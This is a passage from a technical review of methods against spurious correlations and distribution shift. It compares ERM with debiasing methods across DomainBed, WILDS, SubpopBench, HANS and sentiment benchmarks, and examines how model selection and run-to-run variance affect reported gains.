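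Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were careful not to say that the rival methods could never win. Their claim was that a substantial gain over a strong baseline had proved hard to get on these datasets. (Whether the datasets contain the shifts that a method like IRM was built for is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Natural shifts, pretraining and augmentation

WILDS is a useful complement because its shifts come from real applications. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ERM does much worse under the shift, so other methods had plenty of room to improve on it. For instance, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. On wildlife camera photographs, the macro F1 score, which counts every species equally, fell from 47.0% to 31.0% on cameras not used in training.

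*A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* tested CORAL and IRM for new domains and group DRO for subpopulation shifts, but the gaps remained. In their slides on the benchmark, David, Kundaje and colleagues summarised the result as "No improvements over ERM!" Three methods are a small sample, but the ten datasets are much closer to actual use than datasets of cartoons and coloured digits.

A larger study, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, and reported that the field had made progress over ERM. They controlled the shift by choosing two attributes of each image, such as shape and colour, and making one the label. In training, the other attribute was either correlated with the label, very unevenly distributed, or missing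 some of its values. They then tested the models on data where all combinations of the two attributes were equally common.

Most of the progress came from augmentation and from pretraining, in which the network first learns from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different value of the unwanted attribute, such as the same shape in another colour. It needs labels for that attribute, much as group DRO needs group labels. Domain generalisation algorithms, including IRM and CORAL, sometimes helped but were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation.

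No method was best on every dataset. Pretraining gave large gains on the synthetic datasets but did not help on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Random colour changes were essential on two of the synthetic datasets and harmful on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

The results conflict with DomainBed's mostly because the two studies use different baselines. DomainBed's ERM baseline already includes a pretrained network and, on all datasets except those made of digits, strong augmentation. Wiles and colleagues treat pretraining and augmentation as separate methods and compare them with a plain network. But training a pretrained network to minimise average loss on augmented images is still ERM. The two studies largely agree that a special training objective gains little over ERM when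 everything else is equal.

Pretraining also makes small differences in DomainBed-style comparisons hard to interpret. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) froze an ImageNet-pretrained network and trained only its last layer on Office-Home. Average accuracy in new domains was 67.9%, compared with 65.5% when they trained the whole network. On PACS, where most domains look less like ImageNet, freezing the network cut accuracy from 85.3% to 67.3%. A method could therefore beat ERM on Office-Home by changing the pretrained features less, even if it learned nothing useful from the differences between the training domains.

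### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled whether any method reliably beats a well-tuned ERM on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits SWAD and MIRO, both published after the original study, with state-of-the-art results on it. SWAD looks for flat minima, regions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, so it does not target any particular shortcut. But *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a version of ERM with additional tuning, beat all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. The same paper argues that ERM on pooled data is provably suboptimal when the relation between input and label differs between domains, and that a version of ERM that uses domain information can do better.

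Researchers still take the original warning seriously. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) runs unmodified DomainBed ERM as its own control instead of copying accuracies from earlier papers, because a claimed gain can disappear when both methods are tested under the same conditions.

The most direct repetition of the exercise tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets and trained 7,402 networks. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random configurations, and chose among these using validation data from the training domains.

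For sentiment analysis across datasets, ERM was 65.6% accurate and the best method, MOOSA, was 66.6% accurate. Four of the eight specialised methods did worse than ERM. The gains were larger for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, and for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, where another method, MBCD, scored 64.9% and ERM 59.8%.

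Dong and colleagues summarise the gains over ERM as marginal, which is fair for sentiment but seems too pessimistic for fault diagnosis. It also helps to follow single methods across tasks, because picking the best of eight after seeing the results overstates how well specialised methods do. MBCD, which did best on kitchen activities, fell below ERM on both fault diagnosis and sentiment. MOOSA, however, had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training domains. It adds training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, and balances the different inputs. These results are evidence that a specialised method can beat ERM fairly consistently, but not that removing an identified shortcut is the way to do it.

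### SubpopBench

These benchmarks mainly measure accuracy in new domains. The main comparison for worst-group accuracy is SubpopBench, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Change is Hard* (2023). They built it from 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and used it to test 20 algorithms. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best one with three random seeds, training over 10,000 models in total.

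They ran the comparison with group labels available for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. The results below are for the last case, which they consider the hardest and most realistic. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst class, and DFR balances the classes when it retrains the last layer. Testing still uses the true groups. The table also includes JTT and LfF, which are designed to find the conflicting examples without group labels (a later section explains how).

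| Worst-group accuracy (%), groups unknown | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments (toxic comments) | MultiNLI | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 59.9 |
| Resampling by class | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 66.2 |
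| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 60.1 |
| LfF | 75.0 | 53.0 | 13.7 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 52.9 |

DFR had the highest mean, 6.3 points above ERM, but Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert account for more than 90% of its total gain. DFR scored below ERM on six of the 12 datasets, and its median gain was only about half a point. Group DRO's mean gain also depends heavily on one dataset, falling from 4.6 points to 2.0 without CheXpert.

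On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. On MultiNLI, the best alternatives to ERM reached 66.8% against its 66.4%, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation across ERM's own runs (2.3 points). Class balance probably explains part of this. One group makes up 73% of the Waterbirds training images, so one class is far more common than the other and balancing the classes changes the training considerably. The MultiNLI classes are already balanced, so balancing them has almost no effect. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the true groups on MultiNLI, it gained nearly 12 points. The obstacle therefore seems to be the missing group labels more than the task itself.

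Yang and colleagues also sorted the datasets by their main type of shift. The algorithms gave consistent gains where the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. Gains were small where one value of an attribute was rare regardless of the label, and there were generally none where the test data contained attribute values absent from training, such as new backgrounds.

A further experiment balanced the data only for the last layer, not for the feature extractor. This improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but lowered it by 0.4 with unseen attributes. The results for the first two types of shift, but not the third, agree with Kirichenko and colleagues' argument that ERM learns the core features but weights them badly.

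Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. In medical diagnosis, this can mean detecting more of the sick patients in a neglected group but raising more false alarms.

### How model selection decides the result

Training a classifier produces many candidate models, because each hyperparameter setting gives a different model and each run saves many versions, called checkpoints. Choosing among them, known as model selection, requires a validation set and a metric. This is routine in ordinary machine learning, where validation and test data come from the same source. Under a distribution shift, model selection involves an assumption about the test data, just as the training method does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method without a selection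 rule is incomplete.

Checkpoints are usually selected by overall accuracy, which small groups barely affect. If entailments with a negation word are as rare in MultiNLI's validation data as in its training data (0.7%), a checkpoint that is 20 points more accurate on them gains only 0.15 points of overall accuracy. It would be rejected if it were also 0.2 points less accurate on everything else. Selecting by overall accuracy can therefore discard the improvement that a mitigation method made during training.

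Yang and colleagues measured how much choosing checkpoints without group labels lowers worst-group test accuracy on six datasets. They trained models with many methods, used each selection rule to choose a checkpoint, and compared that checkpoint's accuracy with that of an oracle's choice.

| Metric used to choose the checkpoint | Mean loss against the oracle | Loss on CheXpert | Loss on MetaShift |
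|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 30.9 | 1.9 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 2.7 points | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The smallest group makes up 0.3% of the training data in CheXpert and 8.6% in MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. This gap is consistent with the difference between the two columns. Worst-class accuracy did well even though it needs only class labels.

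Choosing by worst-class accuracy can't be a general solution, however. In the worked example from the first section, the ERM classifier is 95% accurate on both classes and the core-only classifier is 80% accurate on both, so the rule would select ERM, whose worst-group accuracy is 0%. The rule works when the neglected group drags down the accuracy of its whole class, but fails when the conflicting examples are the same small fraction of every class.

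The metric used to select checkpoints can make a method look better or worse than it is. If researchers select their own method's checkpoint by worst-class accuracy and ERM's by overall accuracy, two identical training procedures could appear to perform very differently. On these six datasets, the difference between the two rules averages about 13 points, twice the mean gain of DFR over ERM in the full benchmark. If researchers use overall accuracy for both, they may discard the runs in which their method worked, as happens with IRM on Colored MNIST.

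Tuning with group labels raises a similar problem, which is why *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts JTT and DFR in a separate category from ERM. Some papers avoid those labels. For instance, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy when none are available.

Researchers testing methods on new domains may be tempted to use the test domain to select a model. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still does this openly, following DomainBed's oracle rule. Yu and colleagues found that oracle selection added 1.26 points on three domains of NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, and 0.72 points when a single setting had to serve all three test domains. Gains of this size matter because the differences between methods are also small. In DomainBed, the best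 rival led ERM by 0.2 points with ordinary validation.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested validation on whole domains left out of training, which imitates the arrival of a new domain. The tests used product reviews from four categories and several image datasets. On the reviews, this method led to 82.73% accuracy on a new category, compared with 83.07% for the standard rule, which pools validation data from all the training categories. It also required three times as many training runs per setting. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that each trial model is trained on one domain fewer than the final model.

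Zaveri then designed a better rule using two image datasets and tested it unchanged on 14 domains from two others. It gained 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and did worse than pooled validation on nine of the 14. Retraining the same setting with a different random seed typically changed accuracy by more than that, with a median standard deviation of 2.3 points on one of these datasets and 1.2 on the other. A one-point lead over ERM from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

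## Do they improve natural language inference outside the training data?

On natural language inference (NLI), mitigation methods clearly beat ERM on test sets that researchers built so that a particular shortcut fails. With BERT-sized models, most gain 4 to 10 points on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. On NLI datasets not designed around the shortcut, methods of the same kind usually gain zero to two points, and some of that may come from tuning. One 2025 method gained about three points on such data.

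### The shortcuts in SNLI and MultiNLI

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) measured how accurately classifiers could label each dataset from incomplete information. Given only the hypothesis, BERT labelled 61.8% of SNLI and 52.5% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The useful cues include the negation words described earlier and words such as "because", since adding a cause to the premise is an easy way to write a neutral hypothesis. A small network given the words of both sentences, but not their order, reached 81.2% and 66.1%. BERT reached 90.8% and 84.5% with the full sentences.

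These figures overstate the size of the shortcuts because, as He and colleagues point out, even an unordered collection of words narrows down what a sentence could mean. A method that discourages a model from learning anything a classifier can learn from unordered words will therefore also discard some core features.

Word overlap is the shortcut that most of the NLI papers target. HANS tests three forms of it, each a special case of the one before:

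- The hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced".
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept".

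HANS has only two labels, so researchers count both neutral and contradiction predictions as "not entailment". BERT trained by ERM typically scores about 62%, only 12 points more than a model that always follows the shortcut.

### Gains on HANS

The first methods to do well on HANS train the main model alongside a weak model of the shortcut. The table shows results for BERT trained on MultiNLI, with a weak model designed to use word overlap. The last column gives the mean change on ten other datasets for separate models trained on SNLI.

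| Method | Source | MultiNLI accuracy, ERM → method | HANS accuracy, ERM → method | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by 1 − b_y | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 | – |
| Learned mixin | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 | – |
| Learned mixin with penalty, tuned on HANS | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 | – |
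| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 | +1.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 | +1.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, tuned on HANS | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 82.8 | 61.9 → 72.0 | – |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | – |

Most of the methods lose a little accuracy on MultiNLI. Utama and colleagues traced this drop in a product of experts mainly to examples that the weak model already predicts well. Adding the weak model back at test time restored accuracy on MultiNLI but made the results on HANS poor again.

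Confidence regularisation avoids this loss, but not all of its gain comes from the information about word overlap. Utama and colleagues also trained a model to copy an ordinary ERM teacher without flattening any of the teacher's probabilities, and HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Copying a teacher, a general form of regularisation, may therefore account for up to two fifths of the method's improvement.

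The methods also worked nearly as well on HANS when the shortcut wasn't known in advance. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) replaced the handmade weak model with a copy of BERT trained for a few epochs on a small random sample. They had noticed that BERT learns shortcuts first. When they inserted an artificial clue into some MultiNLI examples, the model was soon almost 100% accurate on test examples where the clue was right and almost 0% accurate where it was wrong. With the briefly trained copy as the weak model, three methods scored between 67.7% and 68.6% on HANS, compared with 67.9% to 69.2% for the versions designed for word overlap.

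The drawback is that the copy picks up several shortcuts at once, so the main model learns less from a larger share of the data. Utama and colleagues reduce the resulting loss on MultiNLI by gradually flattening the weak model's predictions during training, so that the main model eventually learns from every example. (A later section covers AGRO, which looks for groups automatically and also has results on NLI.)

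With weaker networks, these methods improve accuracy less outside the training data and reduce it more on MultiNLI. Clark and colleagues also tested a recurrent network without BERT's pretraining. The best method raised its HANS accuracy only from 50.6% to 53.7%, and lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by 2.1 points. One of the simpler networks tested by He and colleagues fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MultiNLI when they trained it against a weak model with handmade features. The network had no access to word order, so it could learn little beyond what the weak model had already learned.

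A crude method can reverse the shortcut. He et al. deleted every training example that the weak model with handmade features got right. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%, and on the first form of HANS it rejected most of the true entailments. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 67.2 to 10.0 for these pairs. Their own method, DRiFt, which is mathematically a product of experts, improved F1 on both entailed and non-entailed pairs.

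### Results on other shortcuts and other datasets

If the methods taught a model to reason better about sentences, a gain on HANS should come with gains on other tests. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this with two shortcuts, word overlap and clues in the hypothesis. They measured reliance on the second with a "hard" subset of MultiNLI, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The results below are for a product of experts, on the half of MultiNLI's evaluation data whose genres are absent from the training data.

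| Shortcut targeted | MultiNLI | Hard subset (clues in the hypothesis) | HANS (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Clues in the hypothesis | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Word overlap | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Targeting one shortcut barely improved results on the test for the other. The small drop on HANS in the second row is within the variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that the model switched from one shortcut to the other. Targeting both shortcuts improved results on both tests, but only because the researchers had identified both in advance.

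He and colleagues did find large gains on HANS after targeting clues in the hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Their weak model was not given the premise, so it could not have measured the overlap between premise and hypothesis. They trained DRiFt for eight epochs and the ERM baseline for four, and the extra training may have helped. The gains could also be due to chance, since the largest was on the part of HANS where results vary most between repeated runs.

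The same experiments included two "stress tests", which add a phrase to MultiNLI examples without changing the right answer. One adds "true is true", which reduces the word overlap between the sentences, and the other adds "false is not true", which introduces a negation. The table gives F1 for the label that the shortcut leads models away from, which is non-entailment on HANS and entailment on the stress tests.

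| Training of BERT | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS, shared words | HANS, unbroken stretch | HANS, grammatical unit | Stress test, overlap | Stress test, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 19.2 | 2.4 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 27.5 | 7.3 |
| DRiFt, unordered words | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| DRiFt, handmade features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 15.0 | 4.3 |

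The version with handmade features did best overall on HANS but scored below ERM on the overlap stress test, although both tests concern word overlap. He et al. suggest that the phrases added in the stress test also make its sentences unlike the training data, so a model can fail on them for reasons other than relying on word overlap. New text from a real source would probably also differ from the training data in several ways at once.

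The broadest early test on data not built to expose a shortcut is summarised in the last column of the first table. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets, including science questions, image captions and several sets converted from other language tasks. Both methods beat ERM on ten of them, with mean gains of 1.2 points for the debiased focal loss and 1.1 for the product of experts. The largest gain was 3.8 points, on the science questions. Accuracy on some datasets stayed low with every method. On a set about pronouns, for example, ERM scored 49.5% and the debiased focal loss 50.7%.

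On the other two datasets, the two halves of MultiNLI's evaluation data, the methods gained nothing and lost up to 0.8 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected no improvement, because workers wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses in much the same way as those in SNLI and left similar clues. The upper rows of the worked example show this situation.

These gains also depend on data from the target. For each dataset, the researchers used its development set to choose the strength of the mitigation from seven values, while ERM had no comparable setting to tune. If a method had no effect and repeated runs on a target varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best of seven runs would still beat their mean by about 1.35 points on average, slightly more than the reported gains. This doesn't show that the gains are due to chance, because the variation on these datasets is unknown and choosing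 among seven settings did not prevent the losses on MultiNLI. But a user without labelled data from the new source should expect smaller gains.

A large gain on HANS may barely affect accuracy elsewhere, because examples that contradict the word-overlap rule can be rare. As noted in the first section, only 261 of the 392,702 MultiNLI training examples (0.07%) contradict the rule in its strict form. If a method made a model 50 points more accurate on such examples and changed nothing else, accuracy on data with the same proportion of them would rise by only 0.03 points. For a gain of one point, they would have to be 30 times as common. The real effect could be somewhat larger, because sentences that overlap heavily but not completely may also mislead a model.

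### Chance and tuning

HANS scores vary widely between repeated runs of the same training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS pairs in which the subject and object trade places, as in the example of the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

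McCoy and colleagues think that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that nothing in ordinary training favours the ones that use grammar. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models that succeed on overlap pairs and those that fail in separate basins (regions of low loss separated by higher loss). The basin a run ends up in seems to depend largely on chance.

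Scores on HANS as a whole vary less, but still considerably. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) trained BERT by ERM five times in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, and HANS accuracy averaged 55.2% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If scores are normally distributed with this spread, two ERM runs will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time.

Chance can't explain the larger gains. Confidence regularisation beat ERM by an average of 8 points over five runs, with standard deviations of about one point for both methods, and several research groups have found gains of similar size. Smaller differences could be due to chance. In the experiments by Honda and colleagues, RISK, a method that removes redundant features, beat ERM by 1.1 points on HANS, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points.

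The ERM baseline also varies between papers, from 55.2% in Honda and colleagues' paper to between 61.1% and 62.4% in the others. This difference is about as large as many of the reported gains.

Some papers also used HANS to choose hyperparameters, which makes it a weaker test. Clark and colleagues did this for the learned mixin with a penalty. To make the comparison fair, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tuned a second version of the debiased focal loss on HANS, trying five values of γ. This raised the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.2. Neither their other HANS results nor those for confidence regularisation involved such tuning.

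It is less clear whether self-debiasing, the method with the briefly trained copy of BERT, was tuned on the challenge sets. Utama and colleagues write that they used these sets only for evaluation, but Honda and colleagues say that the setting for the gradual flattening was tuned on them. When Honda and colleagues chose that setting using MultiNLI alone, self-debiased confidence regularisation still beat ERM on HANS by 8.5 points, so its advantage does not depend on tuning on the challenge sets.

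Even a method with no tuning can benefit from knowledge of the test. The inputs to the weak model that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used for word overlap include three yes-or-no features: whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, whether they form an unbroken stretch of it, and whether they form a grammatical unit. These are the three forms of the shortcut in HANS. The resulting gain shows that the method can remove a shortcut that someone has described precisely, but it is not a fair estimate of performance on a shift nobody has foreseen.

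### Text genres as environments

IRM needs no description of the shortcut, only environments in which the shortcut's strength varies. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues (2021) found little benefit from using MultiNLI's genres (which include fiction, telephone conversations and government reports) as environments, but got better results when they built environments so that a known bias was more common in some than in others.

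A likely reason is that the clues in MultiNLI are about equally reliable in every genre. The hypothesis-only classifier in the first section lost only 1.6 points on unfamiliar genres, whereas the reliability of the colour in Colored MNIST differs by 10 points between the training environments. The IRM penalty grows with the square of this difference, so, other things being equal, a 1.6-point difference would produce about a fortieth of the penalty that a 10-point difference does. IRM would then do little to stop the model from using the clues.

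Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments with inserted shortcuts, described earlier, fit this explanation. The shortcut was right more often in one environment than in the other, for example 90% of the time versus 70%. IRM beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points on reversed test data across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training set. But building such environments requires knowing the shortcut, and anyone who knows it could use a weak model instead.

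### Mixtures of experts and interpolated learning

Honda and colleagues instead let the model learn the shortcuts. They put ten small classifiers, called experts, on top of BERT, along with a router that sets how much weight each expert gets on each example. A penalty during training encourages the router to send different examples to different experts, in the hope that the experts will rely on different features. At test time, the researchers ignore the router and combine the experts using either a plain average or a pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label, then chooses the label for which this is highest.

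Suppose that one expert relies on word overlap and gives 90% to entailment, 4% to neutral and 6% to contradiction. Another detects that the subject and object are swapped, and gives 2%, 28% and 70%. Averaging favours entailment, with 46% against 38% for contradiction. The pessimistic rule instead picks the label whose lowest probability is highest. The lowest values are 2% for entailment, 4% for neutral and 6% for contradiction, so it picks contradiction. A single expert can effectively rule out a label by giving it a low enough probability.

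The pessimistic rule raised HANS accuracy from 55.2% to 67.2%, with all tuning done on MultiNLI. It also lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 81.0%, because a veto is often wrong when the shortcut is right. Honda and colleagues suggest using the rule only when the router behaves unusually. The router penalty, which can be computed without labels, was 0.02 on MultiNLI and 0.63 on HANS. But every HANS pair has the same conspicuous feature, and a more varied dataset might be harder to detect. On a fact-checking task the penalty moved in the opposite direction, and the researchers don't know what threshold to use.

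*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* introduced InterpoLL, the method with the largest gains in the first section. It starts by training a very small model and treats the examples that this model gets wrong as the ones that conflict with a shortcut. Whenever the main model then trains on one of the other examples, InterpoLL mixes its representation with that of a randomly chosen conflicting example that has the same label:

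z = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′),

where f is the part of the network that extracts features, x is the aligned example, x′ is the conflicting one, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. An entailment with high word overlap might, for instance, be mixed with an entailment that shares few words with its premise. The features that signal overlap become weaker in the mixture, while those that the two examples share remain. Every example still contributes fully to training, unlike in the methods that reduce the weight of aligned examples.

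The table gives changes from each paper's own ERM baseline, in points. Korakakis and colleagues tested group DRO and the product of experts with prior information about the groups. Minimax, Weak-learn, RNF and InterpoLL don't use this information. The last column is for models trained on MultiNLI and tested on the out-of-domain NLI data in GLUE-X.

| Method | Source | MultiNLI | HANS | Stress tests | GLUE-X |
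|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, plain average | Honda and colleagues | −1.4 | +8.4 | – | – |
| Experts, pessimistic rule | Honda and colleagues | −3.4 | +12.0 | – | – |
| Group DRO | Korakakis and colleagues | −0.6 | +10.1 | +0.2 | – |
| Product of experts | Korakakis and colleagues | −1.1 | +7.3 | −1.0 | – |
| Minimax | Korakakis and colleagues | −1.4 | +10.0 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Weak-learn | Korakakis and colleagues | −1.1 | +9.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
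| RNF | Korakakis and colleagues | −1.3 | +7.5 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| InterpoLL | Korakakis and colleagues | −0.3 | +13.2 | +3.6 | +2.8 |

Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with nine earlier methods. Each earlier method gained at least 7 points on HANS, but on the stress tests they scored between 1.0 points below ERM and 0.2 points above it. This is the clearest evidence that gains on HANS need not carry over to other robustness tests for the same task. The three earlier methods that they tested on GLUE-X also scored slightly below ERM after training on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset, while InterpoLL gained 2.7 points.

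The same method's gain on HANS also varies between studies. JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes, gained 9.4 points in the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, who list it among the methods that need group information. It gained only 2.1 points when Honda and colleagues tuned on MultiNLI alone.

InterpoLL is therefore the main exception to the pattern of large gains on tests that target a shortcut and small gains on other tests, and it kept its advantage on HANS in larger models with up to three billion parameters. But its gains on GLUE-X may not come entirely from avoiding shortcuts. Korakakis and colleagues describe the mixing as a kind of implicit data augmentation, which can improve accuracy on new data for other reasons. Mixing randomly chosen examples with the same label, whether or not they conflict with a shortcut, would help separate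 the two effects.

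## Do they improve sentiment classification on new sources?

In sentiment classification, most mitigation methods raise or lower accuracy on new sources by about a point. The main exception changes the training data instead of the training objective. When the training data included film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their sentiment, BERT gained about four points on product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, although the training set was small. The same kind of rewriting did not help on NLI.

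### Many weak shortcuts

The shortcuts in sentiment data are mostly ordinary words about the thing under review, while those in NLI come mostly from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and include a few strong ones. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) found that linear classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews treated "romantic", "life" and "both" as strong signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative one. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex among the shortcuts in Amazon kitchen reviews, and "burgers" and "patio" in Yelp reviews.

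Most such words are weak signals. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that an IMDb review containing "love" has an 18.4% higher chance of being positive, although the word may only be part of "love story". Even if the figure means 18.4 percentage points above an even chance, the word adds only ln(0.684/0.316), or 0.77, to the log-odds of a positive label, while the shortcut in the worked example adds 2.94. But a long review contains many such words, and four independent ones that each add 0.77 would together add 3.08, slightly more than the shortcut.

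Several of the earlier methods are hard to apply when there are so many weak cues. Group DRO needs a group for every combination of label and shortcuts, so 20 words that are each present or absent would give 2²¹ groups, or about two million, while IMDb has only 25,000 training reviews. A product of experts has the same problem here as with unordered words in NLI, because a weak model based on the words of a review would also use genuine sentiment words such as "terrible" and "masterpiece".

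Brand names mostly disappear in a new source, whereas the clues in SNLI reappear in MultiNLI. Film reviews hardly ever mention Cuisinart, so a classifier that relies on the name will seldom be misled by it there. The classifier may still do badly because it has never seen the vocabulary of film reviews, and removing the shortcut doesn't teach it that vocabulary.

### Which sources are different enough?

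The standard film review datasets are SST-2, which contains short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and IMDb, whose reviews average more than 200 words. Researchers usually train on one of them and test on the other, or on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews or tweets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that some of these pairs are too similar to be a serious test. They built BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources.

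SST (the three-class version of SST-2) and IMDb have a similarity score of 84.6 out of 100, one of the highest of any pair compared. The score is the cosine similarity between the two datasets' average vectors, after a language model turns each text into a vector.

Amazon was chosen as the training set for sentiment because it is large and covers 29 product categories. The test sets include at most one from each kind of source and exclude candidates too similar to Amazon. Among the rest, preference went to those on which T5, a pretrained language model, lost the most accuracy after being trained on Amazon.

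| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy after training on Amazon | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9 | Training set |
| IMDb | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| SST | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |
| DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |

A dataset that is unlike Amazon is not always hard for the model. IMDb is about as dissimilar to Amazon as SST is, yet the model was as accurate on IMDb as on Amazon. IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes it easier. DynaSent is the most similar to Amazon of the three chosen sets, but the model was least accurate on it, probably because people wrote many of its sentences to fool a sentiment model. This makes DynaSent more like a challenge set than an ordinary new source.

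### Rewriting reviews to reverse the label

Kaushik and colleagues tried to break spurious correlations without listing them. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDb reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change only what was necessary. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest", and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Training on both the original and rewritten reviews is called counterfactual data augmentation.

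It works because workers leave irrelevant words unchanged. Suppose that "horror" appears in 100 reviews, of which 70 are negative and 30 positive. If every rewritten version keeps the word, the combined data have 100 negative and 100 positive reviews containing it, and its contribution to the log-odds falls from ln(70/30), or 0.85, to zero. Group reweighting has the same effect for one known shortcut, while rewriting has it for every word that the workers keep.

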